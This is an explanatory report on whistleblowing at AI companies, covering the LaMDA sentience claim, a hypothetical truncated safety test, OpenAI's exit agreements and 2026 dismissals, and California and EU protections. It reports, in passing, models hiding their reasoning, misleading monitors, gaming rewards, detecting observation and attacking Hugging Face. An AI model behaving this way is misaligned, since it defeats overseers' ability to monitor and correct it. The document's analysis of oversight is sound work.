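In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer, claimed that the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient. He had been testing whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. He took his claim to Google executives, who investigated and rejected it. Google then put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality, and he made his case through the Washington Post and published a transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Google said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It dismissed him that July.

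Most experts also rejected the claim. LaMDA had learned to continue conversations from a huge amount of human writing, in which people often describe their feelings, so it would produce such descriptions whether or not it had any feelings. Lemoine had also asked leading questions. For example, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and it agreed. When Nitasha Tiku, the Post's reporter, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that it had been telling her what she wanted to hear. If so, it may have been doing the same with him. By Goldman's ratio, an answer that LaMDA would give whether or not it was sentient should not change a listener's confidence that it was.

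Lemoine told his superiors first, as De George requires, but he lacked evidence that would convince an impartial observer. De George makes such evidence a condition only of the duty to go public, so his test for permission does little to restrain a sincere employee with weak evidence. This is a gap in the test, and an employee of an AI developer would do well to apply the stricter standard before going public at all.

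A good procedure would have tested Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. Reviewers with no stake in LaMDA, including an outside consciousness specialist bound to confidentiality, could have agreed with him in advance on what would count as evidence for and against the claim. They could have reworded his questions to suggest that LaMDA felt nothing, to see whether it agreed just as readily. Then they could have given him written reasons for their decision and kept the records in case a later system produced better evidence. Google's review may have included some of these steps, but the public learned its conclusion and little about how the reviewers reached it.

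The procedure would also have separated his claim from a better question it raised, which was how Google would recognise a system that had feelings. A person could want an answer to that even if they thought LaMDA plainly had no feelings. An employee could have asked the question in public without revealing any conversations.

Written reasons might not have persuaded Lemoine, who told the Post that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. But a procedure can work without satisfying the person who complains, as long as it establishes whether the complaint is right and gives other people reason to believe the answer.

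### A test cut short

Suppose an evaluator, Ruth, works on biology tests at an AI company that plans to release a model on Friday. In its safety framework, the company promises to run a test of 100 tasks and to treat a score of 60 as a sign of danger. On Monday, Ruth sees in the logs that the test stopped after 40 tasks, and that the model had completed 22 of them. The draft system card says that the company completed the test and that the model stayed below the threshold.

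Ruth knows that the model could still have reached 60 by completing 38 of the remaining 60 tasks. If those tasks were as hard as the first 40, and its true success rate was the 55% it had scored on them, the chance of that was about 12%. The chance rises to about 20% after allowing for the uncertainty of an estimate from only 40 tasks. So she does not know that the model is dangerous, and it probably would have stayed below the threshold. She does have good evidence that the draft card is wrong about the test, unless there is something she hasn't seen.

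| What else could explain it | What would confirm it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Another team ran the other 60 tasks | That team's logs and results | Ruth has nothing to report |
| The company chose to treat the model as dangerous anyway | A dated decision and stronger safeguards | Stopping was reasonable, but the card needs correcting |
| The tasks were faulty, for instance because the answers had leaked into the training data | A record of the fault from before the test stopped | The company needs a replacement test |
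| Somebody stopped the test to meet the release date | Messages to that effect and no replacement test | The company broke its promise and is about to misreport it |

She should first ask the person who ran the test, in writing and without accusing anyone, why it stopped at 40 tasks and whether the rest ran elsewhere. This takes almost no effort, and any innocent explanation would come out within a day. If she gets no answer, or the answer doesn't match the logs, she should tell her manager and the committee that advises on the release, and ask for either the full test or a corrected card before Friday. After that, she should go to the compliance officer and the board.

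Ruth should also decide what she wants. In his practical guide *Whistleblowing*, Martin reports that he usually advised whistleblowers to identify their goals, analyse the situation and consider their options. If Ruth wants the test finished before release, she needs to find someone this week who can delay the launch. If she mainly wants an accurate card, a correction next month would be enough.

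If she has asked the people responsible and the gap is still unexplained, she would be justified in reporting it confidentially to a regulator, if one has authority over the matter. She doesn't need to prove bad faith first, because the regulator can demand the records she hasn't seen. Since the release is only days away, she doesn't need to wait for next month's board meeting. Before she reports, she should speak to her own lawyer, since the company's lawyers act for the company. Her lawyer can tell her which protections apply and whether she may copy any documents. Instead of copying them, it may be safer to note where the records are and let the regulator ask for them.

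Going to the press would be much harder to justify. The company would have to have released the model with a model card she can show is false, and the regulator would have to lack the power to act or have failed to use it. Even then, De George would be unlikely to say she had a duty to go to the press, because she can't show that publicity would prevent any harm. Davis might, because the false statement is based partly on her team's work and her silence would make it less likely to be corrected.

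If she does speak publicly, she can simply say that the company promised 100 tasks, ran 40 and reported the test as complete. She should leave out the tasks, the model's answers, the prompts that produced them and anything about how the safeguards work, because those details could help someone misuse the model. She should also leave out her colleagues' private messages, unless they show who made the decision, and any guess about the motive that she has no evidence for. She shouldn't claim that the model can help make a weapon, because an unfinished test can't establish that.

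## What has happened to AI employees who spoke up?

Outcomes for AI employees who spoke up about safety have varied widely. OpenAI has dismissed several, each time giving a reason other than their criticism, and until 2024 it asked departing employees to promise silence or risk losing pay they had already earned. Hundreds of others have criticised the industry's pace and kept their jobs. Nobody can tell an evaluator in Ruth's position how likely she is to suffer for reporting a problem, because the cases that become public are a skewed sample.

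### Whistleblowers in other industries

The most detailed figures come from outside AI. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases picked at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields, such as what the person reported, to whom, and why.

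The record has gaps, but 17 of these 30 whistleblowers certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have (57% to 67%). Between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers, and four received death threats. At least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, often alongside others, and only 13% reported anonymously. Half first reported to someone outside the organisation, but over 80% made their last report to an outsider, so many who began inside must have given up on the people there.

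These percentages describe famous whistleblowers whose reports got through, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Counting only famous cases could badly distort the rate of retaliation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation. A punished whistleblower makes a better news story, so a list of notable cases might include 10% of those 200 people but only 2% of the other 800. The list would then contain 20 people who suffered retaliation and 16 who didn't, a rate of 56% when the real rate was 20%.

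The lists could also understate retaliation, because an employer that punishes someone early enough may stop the story from coming out. With only 30 cases, chance could put the true rate of retaliation anywhere from about 40% to about 80%, even if the lists were perfectly representative. The study shows that retaliation is common among well-known cases, which is a reason to take the danger seriously, but an AI employee can't use it to estimate her own chances of retaliation.

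The finding about motives may be more reliable. Beri and Baker compare it with a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons even though they stood to receive a share of any money the government recovered. But whistleblowers prefer a flattering account of themselves, and a sincere motive doesn't make a report accurate. Blake Lemoine, for example, seems to have been entirely sincere when he claimed that LaMDA was sentient.

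### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest evidence that an AI company put pressure on its critics is the agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Piper (2024) revealed it in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, a report for Vox. The agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. It also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed, so before the report few outsiders knew that a contract might explain a former employee's silence.

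Departing employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed it and then broke it, could lose all their *vested equity*, the stake in the company that they had already earned as part of their pay. For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported his statement that he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. He later estimated that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

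Sam Altman responded on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such clauses and carried his signature. He may have signed them without studying every provision, but OpenAI had still used the threat to take back equity for its intended purpose, since most departing employees could not know that the company would never carry it out.

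Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Their confidentiality agreements stayed in force.

Publicity changed a policy within days in this case, partly because anyone could read the clause and see what it threatened. Most disputes about the treatment of critics depend instead on what someone said in a meeting, which is harder to check.

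### Earlier dismissals

In April 2024, shortly before the exit agreements became public, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was on the team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and Izmailov had spent time on that team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

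Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which thezvi examined in *OpenAI #8*. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI was poorly protected against theft by foreign spies, and he said the company told him this memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

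Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document. The dispute is about whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have fired a colleague who shared it but hadn't written the memo. Neither is clear from the public record.

Another dispute followed in February 2026. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

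In cases like these, a dismissal soon after a complaint is only weak evidence of retaliation. Safety staff raise concerns as part of their job, so one who is dismissed for any reason will usually have raised a concern recently.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The best-documented case is that of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026. Korbak worked on safety, and the other two worked on alignment. All three wanted companies to preserve the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. People can read it to learn why a model did something, and sometimes to catch it planning to misbehave. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper about this. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

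Some newer designs would let a model reason longer while writing down less of its reasoning. This could make the model more capable, but also harder to monitor. The details of such designs are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so an employee who warns outsiders about a design may find it hard to explain the danger without revealing those details.

Most of the dates below come from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

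| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel |
| July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Wang and many other AI company staff signed a letter calling for slower development |
| August | Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar proposal. METR investigated the attack, with Korbak as OpenAI's technical contact and Greenblatt as a METR contractor |
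| 1 September | The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking |
| Later in September | OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones |
| 1 October | OpenAI dismissed them in simultaneous meetings |
| 8 October | The three published an open letter and their own accounts |
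| 9 October | OpenAI published its reply |

Each of the three fired researchers describes a different conversation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for spending months warning colleagues that they were losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

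Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, but predicted it wouldn't.

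Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to her account, as reported by Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. Her phone showed the executive's messages among her own, and she says she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She told the executive at once and again asked IT to remove her access.

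In their letter, addressed to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three denied being the source for The Information and said they had stayed within the scope of their jobs when dealing with outsiders. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules allowed.

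OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and promised to remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It also agreed that the industry needed to keep frontier models monitorable, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

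The reply did not identify the information or the policies. According to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, OpenAI also did not directly answer when the news site TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken. OpenAI told NPR only that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private and did not expect a public exchange to resolve anything. Describing a leaked secret could also leak it further. These are fair reasons not to publish the details, but they don't explain why the company would withhold the details from the three people themselves, who say they never received a written explanation.

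### The leak inquiry

The Wall Street Journal later reported much of what the statements had left out. OpenAI suspected the three of telling Greenblatt about the internal designs of its models. Investigators examined the phones and found that some of the researchers had messaged him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and set the messages to disappear. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited those settings as a reason for dismissing them. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

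Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. A leaker would have a motive to use them, but so would a careful person with nothing to hide, and Korbak says they are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. Using them also put the researchers at a disadvantage, because a full record of the chats might have cleared them.

Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information and says he never shares such material with reporters.

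OpenAI's wish to protect its designs is not in itself suspicious, since a company that sincerely welcomed outside scrutiny might still dismiss someone for disclosing a design. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff employee-like access, it too told employees not to share details of model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks.

### What each side accepts

Both sides agree that Korbak worked with METR on OpenAI's behalf and used Signal for some of his exchanges with Greenblatt. They also agree that Wang had access to the executive's inbox. The spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to see what Wang did wrong. OpenAI may object to how she used the access, but has not said so publicly in any detail.

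The two sides disagree about whether any of the three gave confidential information to an outsider, whether their dealings with Greenblatt went beyond their jobs, and whether their safety work influenced the decision to dismiss them. These questions are separate. Balesni could have leaked nothing and still lost his job because a manager honestly believed he had. OpenAI could also have found a real but minor breach and used it to remove a troublesome critic, as the three suggest when they call the reasons a pretext.

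Koch and his co-authors base their case for retaliation partly on timing. On 29 September OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing the company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and two days later the company dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with one. The contrast is embarrassing for OpenAI, but the timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because the leak inquiry had begun earlier in September and investigators had examined the phones about a week before the dismissals. The authors are also not neutral, since their work includes helping AI whistleblowers speak out.

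OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations does little to settle the question. A company can share an employee's goal but object to how he pursued it. It can also endorse a goal publicly to limit the damage from just having dismissed the people who advocated it.

The following records would be more useful than any statement so far:

| Record | Would support a breach of confidentiality | Would support retaliation |
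|---|---|---|
| Rules on outside contact that applied in August | Staff needed approval for each exchange, or could not use Signal | The rules were vague, or managers had approved the contact |
| Surviving messages and files sent to Greenblatt | They include design details that OpenAI had not cleared | They include only material that OpenAI had cleared |
| Logs of the executive's inbox | Wang opened many sensitive messages, or passed some on | She opened one message and reported it promptly |
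| Origin of the leak inquiry | Investigators reached the three by tracing who had seen the leaked details | An executive suggested the three because of their views |
| Treatment of other staff | OpenAI dismissed people for the same conduct whether or not they had criticised it | Colleagues who did the same but raised no concerns kept their jobs |

The treatment of other staff may matter most. OpenAI says it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, so even proof that one of the three broke a rule would not explain why it did not forgive that person. The Journal reported that investigators also questioned other people. If some of them had also used Signal for work and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to identify a relevant difference between them and the three.

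Proof that someone else was the source of The Information's article would clear the three of the leak that started the inquiry, but not of the other violations OpenAI says it found. An outside investigator with access to the whole file and a duty to keep it confidential could probably answer most of these questions without publishing any model designs.

### After the dismissals

Politicians took sides before much of this evidence had appeared. On 1 October, Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). At the end of the month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain the company's pause on its models until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity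 incidents’*).

The word "whistleblower" doesn't quite fit the three. By their own account, they argued inside the company, took a concern to a board member and an executive, and revealed nothing confidential to outsiders. If whistleblowing means leaking secrets, they were whistleblowers only if OpenAI's version is true. But the label has little bearing on whether the dismissals were fair, because an employee who raises a danger with the board deserves at least as much protection as one who goes to a newspaper.

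The three had feared that OpenAI would use their departure as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened. METR was among the embedded evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November, though Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the company kept the right to withhold some material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. METR's continued role is only weak evidence against the theory that OpenAI dismissed the three to shut METR out, because ending the relationship after such a public dispute would have hurt the company.

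The effect on other employees is harder to judge. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and there is no independent survey of OpenAI's staff. But his claim is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Employees who hear that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, but don't know which contacts broke the rules, may avoid outside contact altogether. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would be useful whether or not his account of the dispute is right.

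### Speaking without a name

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release. It cited more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed in other outlets' coverage. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described tests in which the models became difficult, and at times impossible, to control. Some models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

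Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two technical worries. One is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn its rewards by cheating or getting around its safeguards. The other is that people lose an important way of catching such behaviour if the model also hides its reasoning. Korbak and Balesni had been warning about this danger.

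Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources also discussed whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed an early stage of a recent model's training to strengthen security. Neither company's reply confirms or disputes the sources' description of how the models behaved.

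Anonymity lets people speak while they still have a job and current information. Kokotajlo could criticise OpenAI under his own name only because he had left and was ready to give up a large sum of money, and a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date. Anonymous sources can also describe the mood at two companies, which no single named employee could do.

Readers can check very little about Axios's sources. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026), Axios interviewed people familiar with internal discussions, who might include former staff or contractors as well as current employees. Readers don't know how many of them had seen the tests and how many had heard about them from colleagues. Several may have been repeating the same second-hand account, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. Even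 two dozen independent witnesses would be a tiny share of the two companies' staff, so their number doesn't show how common the fears are.

Axios's reporters know who the sources are, so they can check some of this. They can ask what each person saw, look for documents and discard rumours. Readers have to trust the reporters, which is reasonable up to a point, but the reporters can't inspect an unreleased model either.

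Anonymity weakens specific claims much less than general ones. When unnamed employees spoke to Reuters about the German wiki, anyone could examine the site's edit history. A claim that control of a model was "at times impossible" can't be checked in the same way. It would be easier to investigate if the sources gave the date of the test, the task and what the model did, but each detail would also help the company identify them.

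Named critics may also be vague. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) put that question to the signatories of the Right to Warn letter, most of whom had given their names. Confidentiality agreements can keep named critics from sharing details that anonymous critics might risk disclosing.

Anonymity in the press also offers limited protection inside the company. OpenAI started asking employees to unlock their phones even though The Information had not named its source. If Korbak, Balesni and Wang are right that none of them was the source, someone else's anonymous disclosure contributed to all three losing their jobs. Employees who deal openly with outsiders are the obvious suspects after a leak, even when that contact is part of their work.

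### Critics who kept their jobs

Any estimate of the risk of speaking up has to include employees who criticised their company and kept their jobs, though they don't attract reporters as dismissals do. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter calling for slower development so that safety work could catch up. According to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, the three dismissed researchers say nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

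Of the three, the Journal identifies only Wang as a signatory. Even if Korbak and Balesni also signed, the three would make up fewer than 1% of the OpenAI employees who did. That is far below the rate of retaliation among the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. This suggests that simply signing the letter was not very dangerous, though the comparison covers only dismissals, and a company can also punish people by denying them promotion or leaving them out of meetings.

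In September, Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on social media that there was a real chance AI could destroy humanity within a decade. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that models increasingly detect when people are watching them, which makes test results less trustworthy. In late November, The New Voice of Ukraine still described both men as holding those jobs.

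Their experience shows that senior staff can voice grave fears about the technology in public and stay employed, but it shows less about what happens to someone who says that a particular executive made a bad decision. Hubinger and Selsam could give their warnings without revealing a secret or accusing a colleague, and by mid-September the chief executives of both companies were calling for a slower pace. The July letter likewise called for the whole industry to change, and signing as a group protected its signatories.

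Korbak, Balesni and Wang had also voiced such general concerns without losing their jobs. Korbak and Balesni differed from most of the other signatories in their close contact with outside researchers. This fits both explanations, since such contact creates opportunities to leak and gives a company more reason to fear a critic. A better comparison would be with other OpenAI staff who worked with outside assessors, which the company says many of its researchers do productively. If OpenAI published the rules they follow and how often it has disciplined anyone for breaking them, its employees would have a much better idea of what they can safely say.

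## Which laws protect AI whistleblowers, and whom do they leave out?

The main laws protecting AI whistleblowers are in California and the European Union. California protects almost any employee who tells an official or a manager that a company is breaking the law. It protects far fewer people who report a danger that breaks no law, and it leaves out most outside evaluators and anyone who goes to the press. EU rules give more protection in some of these cases, and a federal bill has been pending in Congress since May 2025.

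### The parts of a protection statute

An American employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A whistleblower statute forbids dismissing an employee for reporting wrongdoing, and lets an employee dismissed anyway claim compensation or her old job. Some federal statutes protect workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing. Other private-sector workers depend mainly on state law, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI.

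Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where two statutes protect whistleblowers. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers every industry. SB 53, a law on frontier AI, added protection for some employees of companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

Before SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill on frontier models, SB 1047, and then convened the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). That report, by Bommasani and colleagues, took no position on any bill but named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make developers more open. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

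An employee has to satisfy every part of a statute to get its protection:

| Part | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | A breach of any law or regulation | A breach of SB 53's rules for developers, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk |
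| To whom | A government agency, a public inquiry, a manager, or a colleague able to investigate or correct the problem | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague on the risk staff able to investigate or correct the problem |
| On what belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Against what | Retaliation, even for a report that the employer only suspects | Retaliation |
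| With what remedy | A penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the employee, besides other remedies and legal fees | Damages, legal fees and a court order while the case continues |

Both statutes require only reasonable cause, so an employee who had good evidence is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. Section 1102.5 also covers reports that are part of the employee's job (FindLaw). *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that without such wording, an employer can argue that a safety researcher who raised an alarm was only doing her job. Neither statute's list of recipients includes journalists or outside research groups, so contact of the kind that preceded OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 would not by itself count as a protected report.

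SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than it would be in an ordinary lawsuit. Under the text on FindLaw, the employee must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge may also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

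The $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5 is small for this industry. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, so the penalty is less than a week's pay. Employees can also claim other losses, but 44% to 57% of that pay is equity, and courts have not settled how to compensate someone for unvested equity.

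### Dangers that break no law

According to LawAI, the main weakness of section 1102.5 is that it doesn't protect an employee who warns the government about a dangerous release unless the release breaks some law or regulation. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that, with a little coaxing, the model gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon.

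Other laws avoid the problem by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has used this standard for decades, but it covers only government employees. Illinois applies the standard to employees in every industry if they report in good faith. New York's general whistleblower law also covers dangers to public health and safety.

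On a plain reading, "specific" covers a test result about a particular model but not a general fear that AI will end badly. Courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic before an employee may report it, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

SB 53 does require that. It uses nearly the same phrase but adds that the danger must result from a *catastrophic risk*, which it defines narrowly. By the definition on FindLaw, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

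- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

LawAI's biological example would probably qualify, but many serious dangers would not. If a model gave excellent advice on conventional explosives, hundreds of people might die even though the model had done nothing on the list. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack could have reported it as an autonomous cyberattack, but only with reason to expect enormous damage.

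Harm spread across many users is even harder to fit into the definition. Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, gives the example of models that foster emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 could have harmed thousands of people in this way without injuring more than 50 in any one incident.

The definition also excludes information that people could get elsewhere in substantially similar form. That is sensible when a model repeats a textbook, but a company could argue that the exclusion still applies when a model has assembled scattered facts into a usable plan. The law doesn't state how probable a disaster must be before the risk is "material", so an employee who thinks the chance is one in a hundred can't be sure she is covered.

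SB 53 covers few dangers and few people. It protects staff responsible for dealing with the risk of *critical safety incidents*. These include model theft that leads to injury, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An engineer who guards the model against theft probably qualifies, but one who designs the chat window probably doesn't, even if she sits next to the safety team and overhears its discussions.

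An earlier draft of SB 53, which LawAI analysed, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. The enacted law lowered the threshold to 50 but protects only employees.

### Broken promises count as violations

An employee outside the safety team is much better protected if she can point to a breach of the company's own safety framework. SB 53 requires every large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for company staff, explains that a breach of the framework therefore breaks state law and can cost the company up to $1 million. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can bring the same penalty. Section 1102.5 protects any employee in California who reports the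 breach.

Ruth, the evaluator whose company ran 40 of 100 promised tasks, would benefit from this if her company were a large developer. She could report the skipped tasks and the false system card as violations without having to show that the model was dangerous. A colleague in sales who found the same logs could too. But if the company had kept all its promises and that colleague found convincing evidence that the model would help someone kill thousands of people, neither statute would protect her, or most other staff, for reporting it.

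The company also writes the framework, and a vague one leaves staff with fewer violations to report. If the company promises to run 100 tasks, stopping at 40 is a violation, but if it promises only "appropriate testing", an employee would struggle to show that 40 were too few.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports than California's SB 53. Kodama and Chen call the two laws otherwise quite similar, but don't compare them on whistleblowing. Employees in New York and Illinois don't need an AI-specific law to protect them when they report a danger that breaks no law, because their states' general whistleblower laws already do.

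### Contracts and trade secrets

American law usually lets adults sign away their rights, so OpenAI could once ask departing staff to agree to lifelong silence. A court may refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees want to risk being sued.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop the safety staff it covers from making a protected report. LawAI had warned that the draft mentioned only rules, regulations and policies, and so might not cover an agreement with an individual employee. The enacted version also names contracts, but section 1102.5, which everyone else at the company relies on, still mentions only rules, regulations and policies. Neither statute protects disclosures to newspapers, so neither stops a company from forbidding its staff to make them.

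An employee who discloses a trade secret can lose legal protection, even when reporting to the government. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for disclosing a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses one in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not cover an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate against covered staff and has no exception for trade secrets, but it doesn't expressly grant immunity from trade-secret claims.

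In finance, SEC Rule 21F-17 goes further than any of these laws. It makes it an offence to impede someone from reporting to the agency, even if nobody is actually silenced. Sayidali and colleagues write that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. They favour a similar rule for AI because an unenforceable agreement can still frighten employees who think it is binding.

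### Europe and the companies' own channels

Dangerous conduct is less likely to be legal in the European Union, because its AI Act imposes safety requirements on developers of the most powerful models. A Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet those requirements, and its signatories must assess and manage the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company that ignored a serious danger in one of these areas might therefore be breaking the law, and an employee could report it as a breach.

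Since August 2026, the EU Whistleblowing Directive has given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts come under EU law. The European AI Office accepts reports through an online tool. The directive also requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give the whistleblower substantive feedback within three months.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to maintain internal channels for raising concerns, let staff challenge decisions about risk, and tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. They also promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about a systemic risk, if the person learned it through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. The promise isn't limited to employees or to illegal acts, so on its face it would cover a contracted evaluator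 who reports a danger that breaks no law. Meta declined to sign and has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

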